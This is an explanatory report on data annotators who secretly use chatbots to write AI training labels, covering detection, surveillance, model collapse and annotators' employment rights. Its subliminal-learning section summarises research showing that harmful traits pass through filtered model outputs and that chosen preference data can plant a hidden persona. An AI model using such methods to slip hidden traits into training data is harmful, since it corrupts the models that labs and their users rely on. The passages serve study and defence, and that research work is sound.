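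Suppose a chemist in Toronto passes Outlier's checks, then rents the account to a student in Nairobi, who answers the questions with ChatGPT. The provenance record would list a qualified chemist who has never seen the task. The chemist could not explain a label if Google asked, and the student could rent another account if Scale AI closed this one. Even if the student did excellent work without AI, the record would still be wrong about who did it.

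Scale AI now collects far more information about its workers. On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the company in four countries. Noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the complaints, which allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, an identity-verification company, and the complaints describe repeated checks. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the tracking data was detailed enough to rebuild a whole work session as a video.

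Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no regulator has established wrongdoing.

Repeated face checks make it harder to rent out an account. A replay of a session could show whether an annotator typed an answer or pasted it in, which could also protect an honest annotator whom a detector had wrongly flagged. But the vendor holds the recording, so the annotator and the lab can use it only if the vendor shares it.

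### Labels copied from a rival's model

Business Insider separately reported that contractors working for Scale AI compared Google's answers with ChatGPT's. Google and Scale AI denied using ChatGPT's output for training.

Labs routinely test their models against competitors' models, and these comparisons need not involve training. Google was only testing Bard if it just counted how often annotators preferred Bard's answer. If it had used the same ratings to train a reward model, ChatGPT's answers would have been part of the training data, even if Bard never learned to copy sentences from them. The annotators' task could look the same in both cases, so the contractors may not have known how their ratings were used.

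The denial is also hard to reconcile with the Bulba documents, unless Scale AI's filters worked very well. Annotators on that project submitted text from GPT models without permission. Google and Scale AI may never have intended to train on that text, but they can be sure they avoided doing so only if someone caught all of it before training.

OpenAI's terms of use forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. An annotator who signs up for ChatGPT accepts those terms and may break them by pasting its reasoning into a label for a rival chatbot. The terms also give users ownership of the output, so OpenAI would probably claim breach of contract rather than copyright infringement. The annotator could reply that someone else developed the competing model, perhaps a client the annotator couldn't name.

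OpenAI would have a harder case against a lab that received the text unknowingly, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Its case would be stronger if the lab or vendor had told annotators to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's restriction also covers developing a competing model, not just training one. Using side-by-side comparisons to decide what to fix in Bard could arguably count as development, so denying that ChatGPT's output went into training does not settle whether the restriction was broken. Scale AI similarly bars its own customers from using its services to "create, train, develop, or improve similar or competitive products".

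Google's standard supplier contract would pass much of this risk to the vendor. The vendor promises that its work will not put it or its personnel in breach of obligations to anyone else, and it must cover Google's losses from third-party claims if it breaks that promise. On those terms, Scale AI could owe Google money because one annotator used ChatGPT, even if nobody at Scale AI knew. To recover that money from the annotator, Scale AI would first have to find out who was using the account.

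## Contractors dismissed from OpenAI projects for using AI, 2026

Scale AI told its supervisors to look for AI-written labels with a detector, ZeroGPT, but reviewers on OpenAI projects may not use detectors and have to recognize AI-written work by reading it. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media on September 22, Cox (2026) reported that contractors had lost their jobs through such reviews. Cox quotes internal documents and draws on accounts from contractors who stayed anonymous because they were not allowed to speak to the press.

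### What the documents show and what the contractors said

A week earlier, Cox (2026) had described one of these projects in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. Hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT, then rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as a person. Other projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to one internal document.

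Another document tells reviewers, "Do not use AI detection tools, or AI yourself". It calls GPTZero and similar detectors unreliable and prohibits using Grammarly (a writing assistant) or AI translation for reviewing, feedback and comments. Reviewers should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and they must not tell annotators why they suspect them, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for".

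The evidence for the dismissals comes mostly from the contractors. Two of the three who worked on OpenAI projects told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said, without giving a count, that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said "I just needed a little boost" and that the work had brought no joy or sense of contributing to society.

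Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. "Our contracts strictly prohibit the use of LLMs [large language models] to complete projects," a Mercor spokesperson said, adding that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. This does not establish how many people Mercor has removed or how often it was right. OpenAI, which trains on the labels, declined to comment, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

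A fourth contractor had trained models for various AI companies, so this account may not involve OpenAI. The contractor sometimes chose answers at random, or picked the worst one to sabotage the training, and said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse". Rules against using AI don't cover this, and a reviewer looking for AI-written text would miss it. A lab could detect it by comparing several people's ratings of the same answers.

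### What the ban covers

Mercor's published rules are looser than its statement. Its *LLM Usage Policy* allows annotators to use a chatbot to correct grammar and lightly adjust tone, as long as the ideas and structure remain their own. They may not use one to evaluate a model's responses, write justifications or predict what a piece of code will do. Projects can set stricter rules, such as the reviewers' ban on Grammarly, so annotators could lose a contract for doing something that another project allows. Permitted use can also look like a violation, because a chatbot asked only to fix grammar may add an em dash, and reviewers look for those.

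iMerit, another data vendor, forbids far more. The contract clause in iMerit's *AI Training & Integrity* bans annotators from using "AI Technologies" in their work and defines these to include all machine learning, even linear regression. Read literally, that would rule out a modern search engine or the trend line in a spreadsheet. Almost everyone would be in breach, which leaves the vendor to decide whose breach matters.

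The penalties are also less clear than Mercor's statement suggests. Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct* lists three, from lightest to heaviest: cutting or reversing pay for the affected work, removal from projects for repeated or severe violations, and suspension from the platform. If Mercor immediately removes everyone it catches using AI on a task, it must treat any such use as a severe violation.

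iMerit promises to review appeals from people it removes and lets them submit more information or context. A Mercor help page tells anyone "offboarded unexpectedly" to email support with the project name, their last working day and any earlier messages. Whether a contractor has a legal remedy depends largely on who counts as their employer.

### Judging the overall pattern

Cox reports that reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. In related Slack channels, people post examples and ask, "Is this AI?" One contractor said the answer is usually yes. But the people answering are guessing too, and only suspicious examples get posted. A reviewer who wrongly accuses someone may never find out, particularly if the accused person doesn't know what to rebut.

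Human readers can be good at spotting AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had five frequent users judge 300 articles, and the majority vote was wrong only once. That is better than most detection software and supports OpenAI's reviewers in trusting people over detectors. But those readers judged whole articles, and their five votes were combined. A justification on the NVIDIA project described earlier was only 10 to 50 words long, and a single reviewer may have to decide whether AI wrote it.

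Combining several signs of AI use helps most when the signs are independent. Suppose 10% of annotators use AI, and each of three independent signs is three times as common in their work as in everyone else's. The odds that a given annotator used AI start at 1 to 9. Finding all three signs multiplies the odds by 27, to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. If the vendor dismissed everyone whose work showed all three signs, a quarter of those dismissed would not have used AI.

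In practice the signs are not independent. A former copy editor might like em dashes, reuse stock phrases and work fast because of that career. If the three signs together are only five times as common among AI users as among other workers, the probability that the worker used AI drops to 36%. Checking more of the copy editor's submissions adds little evidence, since they will contain em dashes too.

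People writing in a second language face a particular risk of being wrongly accused of using AI. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified about 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. OpenAI's reviewers don't use detectors, but those who look for repetitive words may make the same mistake.

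A deeper problem with judging the prose is that it shows at most who chose the words. A Brazilian doctor might compare two answers carefully, write the reasons in Portuguese and have a chatbot translate them. The text would look machine-made even though the doctor made the judgement. Another annotator might ask ChatGPT which answer is better and then explain its choice in their own clumsy English. A reviewer is more likely to flag the doctor's label, although the other annotator's is worse for the lab.

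Keeping the signs of AI use secret makes it harder for annotators to remove them, but many people already know about em dashes, and chatbots can rewrite their own prose to sound more human. The secrecy does more harm to honest annotators, who can't answer an accusation they haven't heard. A vendor could show an annotator the disputed passage and ask them to explain their reasoning without revealing what raised the suspicion. This would take a reviewer a few minutes, and an annotator who had done the work could usually answer.

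### What monitoring software adds

Mercor also has evidence from Insightful, a program its annotators run. Insightful logs their time, takes a small number of screenshots per hour and collects what Mercor calls "activity signals". Mercor says the program doesn't access private files or applications unless the annotator opens them while the timer is running.

If Insightful takes three screenshots an hour at random moments, and an annotator has ChatGPT on the screen for two minutes of each hour, there is about a 10% chance that a screenshot will show it in any one hour and an 87% chance over 20 hours. A screenshot of a chatbot evaluating the answers is much better evidence of AI use than an em dash. However, the screenshots won't show ChatGPT if the annotator uses it on a phone.

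Annotators can also turn off the timer, Insightful. For a later feature about workers who train AI, Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the data business. A Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a retail expert who had to write requests that a model would fail. The time allowed for each task shrank from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The expert turned off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they couldn't answer it, and then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. If it did, the chatbot rewrote it.

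Monitoring can also make honest workers look as if they used AI. Chris, another worker in the feature, feared being removed for working slowly. He read the instructions with Insightful turned off, and when he ran over the time limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid. His recorded times would have been shorter than his real ones, and unusually fast work is one of the signs of AI use. A vendor that pushes people to work faster and also treats speed as suspicious will accuse some workers who only looked fast because they worked unrecorded hours.

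Since July 17, 2026, Mercor has also blocked sign-ins through VPNs and proxies, with no individual exceptions. The block covers iCloud Private Relay, an Apple privacy feature that many subscribers have on by default. The policy may make it harder to rent out an account, but it does not stop an annotator at home from opening ChatGPT.

The recordings also create risks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes at least seven class actions that followed a data breach at a third party. The breach allegedly exposed facial biometric data, recorded job interviews and screenshots of workers' computers. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shares monitoring data with its clients. If so, a client could check how an annotator worked, but the annotator would have even less control over who sees their screen.

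### Model collapse

Cox and Dzieza both connect the ban to model collapse, a decline in quality that can occur when AI models train on text from earlier models. One cause is that rare content disappears. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one of every 1,000 sentences, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those sentences. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them contains the phrase. If the next model then trains only on the successor's output, the phrase is permanently lost. Common phrases survive, so the text gets blander. Each model also makes its own mistakes, which the next one learns.

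Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in each round, the decline was much smaller.

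Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) took up that exception in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They argued that replacing all the old data at every step is unrealistic, because people keep their old data and add to it. In their experiments, small language models got worse when each generation's text replaced the last, but not when it accumulated alongside the human text. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they could calculate why. If synthetic data replaces the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total by round n, and its noise adds only 1/n² as much error as the first batch's. The total error can then never exceed

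1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. In its mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

Runaway collapse seems unlikely at OpenAI. The company can keep its older human text, and the answers annotators paste from ChatGPT are a small addition to it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) notes that Cox's report does not prove collapse in OpenAI's systems. A smaller loss is more plausible, in which OpenAI pays for new human writing but gets text its models could already produce. Undisclosed AI assistance makes this loss harder to fix because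 the company can't give less weight to synthetic text it believes is human.

These experiments concern text that a model learns to imitate, such as an ideal answer or a written-out chain of reasoning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, the chatbot trains on its own answers, so the lab deliberately uses synthetic text and relies on ratings to separate good answers from bad ones.

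That kind of selection can prevent collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained models on generated news summaries and on generated solutions to a matrix problem. Performance suffered when they used the generated data unfiltered, but even imperfect selection of the better examples prevented this. A rater who copies a chatbot weakens the protection if the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose ChatGPT sometimes writes that a certain drug is safe during pregnancy when it isn't. When comparing two answers, it will also tend to choose the one that repeats this error, which a pharmacist would not do.

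### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only number sequences, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers and worked solutions to math problems, even after filtering.

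The effect mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers think this is because models with the same starting weights respond to training in related ways. When such a student learns to imitate any of the teacher's output, its weights move toward the teacher's, and it picks up other traits from the teacher too. They proved a version of this for a single small training step.

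Because the effect depends on shared origins, using ChatGPT to cheat on an OpenAI project is riskier for the new model than using a rival's chatbot. If the new model and the one behind ChatGPT descend from the same base, ideal answers pasted from ChatGPT could pass on the older model's habits. Even if a reviewer removed every flattering sentence, those answers might still make the new model more sycophantic. But the effect is probably much weaker in practice. Cloud and colleagues trained each student on thousands of examples from one teacher with one strong trait, while annotators who cheat use various chatbots and their text is mixed with other people's.

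A rating can hold far less hidden information than a page of text. NVIDIA's scale has six options, or about 2.6 bits per rating, so all 40,000 labels in the dataset would fit into 13 kilobytes. Even so, a set of preferences can carry a hidden trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing examples from ordinary preference datasets so that a model trained on them acquires an unrelated trait, such as a new persona. Unlike the owl effect, this worked across different kinds of model. But the researchers chose the examples to produce the trait, and someone who copies ChatGPT's verdicts is not doing this, so the experiment does not show that copied ratings usually carry hidden traits.

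### Why a lab may want human judgement anyway

Confidentiality is one of the best reasons for the ban. The contractors on Project Lily read real users' conversations. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. A contractor who pastes a conversation into an outside chatbot sends any sensitive details left in it to another company. iMerit similarly warns its annotators that even text that seems harmless could reveal private details about a project. The risk is the same whether contractors use the chatbot for rating or writing, and it would remain even if the chatbot's judgement were perfect.

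Price is another reason. International Business Times mentions reported pay of more than $50 an hour on some Project Lily assignments. OpenAI can have ChatGPT rate a reply for a tiny fraction of that, and it would know which model and instructions produced the rating. It pays people to find out where their judgments differ from the model's output. On a project meant to make ChatGPT less flattering, a contractor who uses ChatGPT to judge replies is consulting the model whose tendency to flatter the lab is trying to correct.

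Mercor tells its annotators that many of its requests are written to deceive even the most advanced models. Chatbots are least reliable on these requests, which are the ones the lab most needs labeled. But models have improved quickly, and a current chatbot may well be more accurate than a tired annotator on an ordinary question. A lab that wants that accuracy can give annotators a chatbot, as some labs do, and record what it contributed.

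The retail expert's case is harder to judge. The job was to find a request that a model would fail, and it is easy to test whether the model fails. If it did, the request was useful to the lab whether a person or a chatbot came up with it. The lab would still need someone who knows retail to write the correct answer and the grading rubric, since the chatbots that helped write the request may not be able to answer it.

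## Who employs annotators and how they can contest a dismissal

Most annotators work as independent contractors. The law treats a contractor as a separate business, so a data vendor that removes one for suspected AI use is legally ending a purchase of services. The annotator's rights come mostly from a contract that the vendor wrote. Employees have some rights that no contract can take away, and annotators in several lawsuits argue that they are employees.

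### What a contractor can demand after an accusation

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an annotator in India who spent about three days comparing chatbot answers for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and earned roughly $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended the annotator's account, saying by email that the annotator had breached its policy. The annotator contacted Outlier but received no proper response and no money. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions, so only the annotator's side is public.

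A contractor in the United States has few ways to contest such a decision. No general law requires a vendor to give contractors notice, reasons or an appeal, so these exist only if the contract or the vendor's policies provide them. Outlier also makes no "promise of work" in its terms, so it can leave an account open and send no tasks. 凤凰网's feature describes Katya, a writer whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she started. Several days later, a supervisor announced that it was over. Nobody had accused Katya of anything, but an annotator whose work stops this way may not be able to tell whether the project ended or a reviewer suspected them of using AI.

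Becoming an employee would only partly help an annotator contest a dismissal. In nearly every US state, an employer can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't an illegal one such as race or union activity. Kenya's Employment Act requires an employer to explain the accusation and hear the employee's answer before dismissing them for misconduct. Employee status would therefore protect an annotator wrongly accused of using ChatGPT more in Nairobi than in Texas.

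In the United States, the main advantage of being an employee rather than a contractor is that pay is better protected. An employer must generally pay for every hour an employee works, even if the work is poor, and California bars employers from taking back wages they have paid. A contractor's agreement can let the vendor refuse or reverse payment for work it believes a chatbot wrote. After 20 hours of work at $50 an hour, a contractor accused of using a chatbot could lose the job and $1,000 in pay, while an employee in California would normally lose only the job.

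Employee status would also affect pay for training. John, an Outlier annotator in Brighton, told AlgorithmWatch that he had done about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months. With the training hours included, his advertised rate of $15 an hour fell to $11.25.

Confidentiality terms make a dispute harder to pursue. Outlier's annotators sign non-disclosure agreements, and one told AlgorithmWatch that the company strictly forbids them to discuss who the client might be. An accused annotator can't ask an unknown client to review the label, and risks breaking the agreement by showing the label to a colleague or journalist. Federal trade-secrets law does protect people, including contractors, who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

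### The tests for who is an employee

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut this, a company must pass all three parts of the "ABC test", which King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains. (King & Siegel is a law firm that represents workers.) The company has to prove that:

- **A:** the worker is free from its control in doing the work, both under the contract and in practice;
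- **B:** the work is outside the company's usual business;
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Part B is the hardest for a data vendor to meet, because it sells labels and annotators make them. Since the vendor also sets annotators' pay, trains them and reviews their work before delivery, it would have difficulty arguing that it is only a marketplace where experts meet labs. The result under part C varies more. A chemist who consults for several firms may well have an independent business, but someone who works only through Outlier probably doesn't.

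How a vendor polices AI use matters for part A. Any buyer can specify what it wants, so a publisher could forbid a freelance author to use AI without becoming the author's employer. Taking screenshots to see how someone works looks much more like supervision, so a vendor that monitors annotators closely enough to prove they used AI also creates evidence that it employs them.

The test for the federal minimum wage does not presume that a worker is an employee. Judges decide whether the worker depends economically on the company or is in business for themselves, weighing factors such as control, investment, skill and the length of the relationship. Under federal tax law, a worker's status depends mainly on whether the company has the right to control how they work. The same annotator could therefore be an employee under California's wage law and a contractor under federal law.

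A worker can also have more than one employer. Under California wage law, a company can be an employer if it controls wages, hours or working conditions, even through another company. A lab that only specifies the labels it wants probably isn't the annotators' employer, but it would have a weaker argument if it also set their hours and told the vendor whom to remove.

### The suits against Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

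Steve McKinney, a former Outlier annotator, sued Scale AI, its top executives and the staffing firm HireArt in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale AI recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or denied their pay when a project ran past its time limit. King & Siegel add that the complaint called the company's control "Orwellian" and cited software that took periodic screenshots.

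Scale AI disputed the claims, then agreed to a $12.5 million settlement without admitting liability. The court granted preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who worked as Scale AI contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. If 10,000 people shared the fund equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. King & Siegel see the payment as a sign that Scale AI would have struggled with parts A and B. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The settlement does not decide whether annotators are employees.

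Other suits against Scale AI raised different issues:

- An October 2024 suit in federal court alleged that Scale AI, Outlier and HireArt dismissed more than 500 workers without the required 60 days' notice, AlgorithmWatch reports. US law requires this notice for mass layoffs of employees, so a vendor can end a project for hundreds of true contractors overnight.
- In January 2025, an annotator in San Diego sued over unpaid overtime and rest periods.
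- Outlier annotators also sued over psychological harm. Plaintiffs said they had to discuss topics such as "How to poison a person?" with a chatbot, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Scale AI declined to comment on the cases but said it warns workers about such topics, lets them stop a task at any time and offers mental-health resources.

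Even employees have complained about unpaid hours. Gazetteer SF describes a suit by a former full-time employee who said Scale AI's time-tracking software didn't record meetings and phone calls. The US Labor Department dropped its investigation of Scale AI, ending one route to a federal decision on the company's pay practices.

The law firm behind one of the Scale AI suits brought a similar class action against Surge AI in California in 2025. The complaint alleges that Surge tightly controls how and when its contractors work and doesn't pay for the training and tests they must complete before joining a project (Dzieza, *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*). Dzieza had found both problems across the industry two years earlier. If the unpaid tests are part of the job, part B of the ABC test would again be hard for the company to meet. Surge could still argue that some of the tests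 are ordinary job applications, which employers don't have to pay for.

In May 2026, a plaintiff named White sued Mercor in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

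Arbitration is a private hearing, usually for one worker at a time. If each of Mercor's 30,000 workers had lost $1,000, their claims would total $30 million, but few lawyers would take a single $1,000 claim. Law firms sometimes file thousands of individual claims at once, which can be expensive for a company that has agreed to pay the arbitration fees. An arbitrator's decision wouldn't settle the status of annotators at other companies.

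### Meta, Sama and the moderators in Nairobi

The best-known attempt to hold a client responsible for a contractor's workers comes from content moderation, the review of posts for violence and other banned material. Facebook's owner, Meta, hired the outsourcing company Sama to do this work in Nairobi. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) notes that Sama is also a data vendor that has worked for OpenAI.

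Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 over working conditions, psychological harm and the suppression of a union. In 2023, more than 180 moderators brought a second case after losing their jobs when Sama stopped moderating for Meta. Meta replied that a Kenyan court had no authority over it because it had no operations in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators.

In an interim ruling in June 2023, a judge of Kenya's employment court treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer and Sama as its agent. The judge reasoned that the moderators did Meta's work, on its systems and to its performance standards. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenge and let both cases go ahead. Neither ruling decided whether Meta owed the moderators anything.

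The same reasoning could apply to a lab whose annotators work on its software and must meet its accuracy targets. It fits less well where the vendor runs its own platform, writes the instructions and combines orders from several clients. The moderators also knew they were working for Facebook, whereas an annotator who knows the client only by a code name would have to find out whom to sue.

### California's law on automated dismissals

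Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated worker discipline in October 2025, saying its rules were too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). A narrower successor, Senate Bill 947, became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect on July 1, 2027.

The final text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. Such systems include software that produces a score or classification to assist a human decision, which would cover an AI-text detector. If an employer relies primarily on a detector's score, a person must corroborate it with other evidence, such as the employee's work, or the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on such a system, name a human contact and, on request, describe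 the employee's data that the system used.

These rules would have helped many annotators if legislators had kept an earlier version. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that the bill once defined "worker" to include independent contractors, and Mondaq, a legal news site, expected it to apply to gig platforms. Amendments narrowed it:

| | Earlier versions | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
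| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions affected | Discipline, termination and account deactivation | Discipline and termination |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months of relevant data | A description of the relevant data |
| Private lawsuits | Workers could sue for damages | No private right to sue |

An annotator could still claim to be a misclassified employee, especially since the law defines "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work". But the annotator would have to persuade a public official to act. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, 2026) lists the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors as enforcers. The penalty is $500 per violation, but *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) also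 lists reinstatement, which could be worth far more, among the possible remedies.

The law would not protect even an employee if a reviewer read their work and decided that it sounded like ChatGPT, because no automated system would be involved. The definition also excludes "identity and access management tools", which may exempt software that locks an account over a suspicious login.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

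The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives some rights to everyone who works through a digital platform and others only to employees.

The directive presumes employment when facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove the person is self-employed, as Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains. National law and collective agreements still determine what counts as direction and control, so the same annotator could be an employee in one member state and self-employed in another.

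For someone accused of using AI, the rules on automated decisions may matter more, because they also protect the self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must:

1. give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect;
2. offer a human contact who can discuss the decision;
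3. review the decision on request and reply within two weeks;
4. correct a decision that violated the person's rights, or pay compensation if it can't.

A vendor that suspended an annotator in Milan over a detector score would therefore have to give reasons for the suspension, whatever the contract called the annotator. As in California, this duty would not apply if a reviewer reached the same conclusion without software.

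The directive includes online work and applies to foreign companies if the person works in the EU. It covers annotation platforms that organize paid work at a client's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier appears to meet these conditions, since it distributes tasks online and times annotators with Hubstaff's software. A lab that hires a few experts directly and manages them by email probably doesn't. The directive doesn't protect an annotator in Nairobi, even one working for a lab in Paris.

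Only four member states wrote these rules into national law by the December 2, 2026, deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

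The delay matters because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a member state passes a law to implement it. An annotator in Germany can't sue Outlier just for breaking the directive, though German courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. The EU's data protection law already lets people contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but a vendor can avoid that rule by giving a person a meaningful role in the decision.

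Subcontracting is another weakness. The directive requires states to give people hired through intermediaries the same protection, but lets each state choose how. An annotator with a contract from a staffing firm, an account with a data vendor and tasks from a lab could spend months working out which company owes them an explanation. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), a study of German food delivery, supports making platforms employ their riders directly.

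Global rules are further off. In June 2025, delegates to the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, decided to draft a binding convention on platform work. A second round of talks is scheduled for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification often takes years.

### The companies' case for contractor status

Outlier describes its work as "a flexible, low-commitment option for earning additional income", and some annotators agree. One told AlgorithmWatch that they choose their own hours and way of working. The sociologist Mira Wallis heard a worker list the difficulties of platform work but still conclude, "I know that I'm free."

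Contractor status also suits the way labs buy labels. A lab may need 50 tax lawyers for a week and then none for six months, and the lawyers may already have full-time jobs. Other annotators work for several vendors at once. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, told AFP that she works for five platforms. Calling all five her employer in the usual sense would be odd, though each could still owe her pay for the hours she worked for it.

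Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates are at or above the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. The listed rates may be, but AlgorithmWatch's interviewees said unpaid training and meetings lowered their real earnings. An annotator in Germany estimated earning $7 an hour.

Employment doesn't require fixed hours, so a vendor could let employees choose when to work. The obstacle is cost, since an employer may have to pay for training, overtime and some of the time people spend waiting for tasks. A vendor facing those costs would probably hire fewer annotators and give each of them more work. This would suit people who depend on annotation for a living, but some who want only a few hours a week would lose the work.

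The case for contractor status is strong for a lawyer who spends a few evenings on a project and negotiates the fee, but much weaker for someone who works 40 hours a week at a rate the vendor sets, under a timer the vendor controls.

### What workers' groups and the Partnership on AI ask for

Many annotators could not easily afford to lose a job over a false accusation. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, 25% relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The union wants AI companies and their contractors to let workers organize and bargain collectively without fear of violating non-disclosure agreements. Being classified as an independent contractor is an obstacle here too, because the main US law protecting unions excludes those workers.

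Kenya's Data Labelers Association had about 800 members in October 2025. Dawn reports that Kenya has no law specifically on annotation and that the association was preparing a code of conduct for the big platforms. The association's demands include better pay and benefits, mental-health care and an end to what Koebler calls "draconian" non-disclosure agreements. Such a code can't force a vendor to hear an appeal, but an association can collect similar complaints from annotators who would otherwise never meet. Milagros Miceli, who researches data work in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that annotators' isolation from each other is a major problem for collective bargaining.

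The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, published guidelines for buyers of data work in 2022. It asks them to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot before starting a project, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and give workers a regular way to communicate with the project team.

The guidelines are voluntary, but a lab could write them into its contract with a vendor. A pilot would show whether annotators can finish a task in the time allowed, before anyone has a reason to use a chatbot to finish on time. A direct channel to the project team would let an accused annotator explain a disputed label to someone who knows what the lab wanted.

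## An experiment with labels suggested by a model and approved by people

When a buyer supplies a model's answer and asks an annotator to approve or change it, it is hard to say whose judgment the label records. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this arrangement at MIT with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. They wanted to measure how much a model's suggestion changes the labels people submit when they are free to reject the suggestion.

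### Two hundred quotes about the pandemic

The main test used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York City about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written 20 labels for these conversations, including "Employers" (for people whose job influenced a health decision) and "Mistrust or Skepticism". A quote could have several labels or none.

The researchers hired annotators on Prolific at $12 an hour and gave each about 20 quotes. Five people labeled every quote independently. A control group saw only the quotes, while three other groups also saw the labels that GPT-4 had picked:

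- as a list headed "Suggested tags";
- as the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI";
- as highlighted options in the form itself.

The team repeated the first version with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and again with GPT-4 on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

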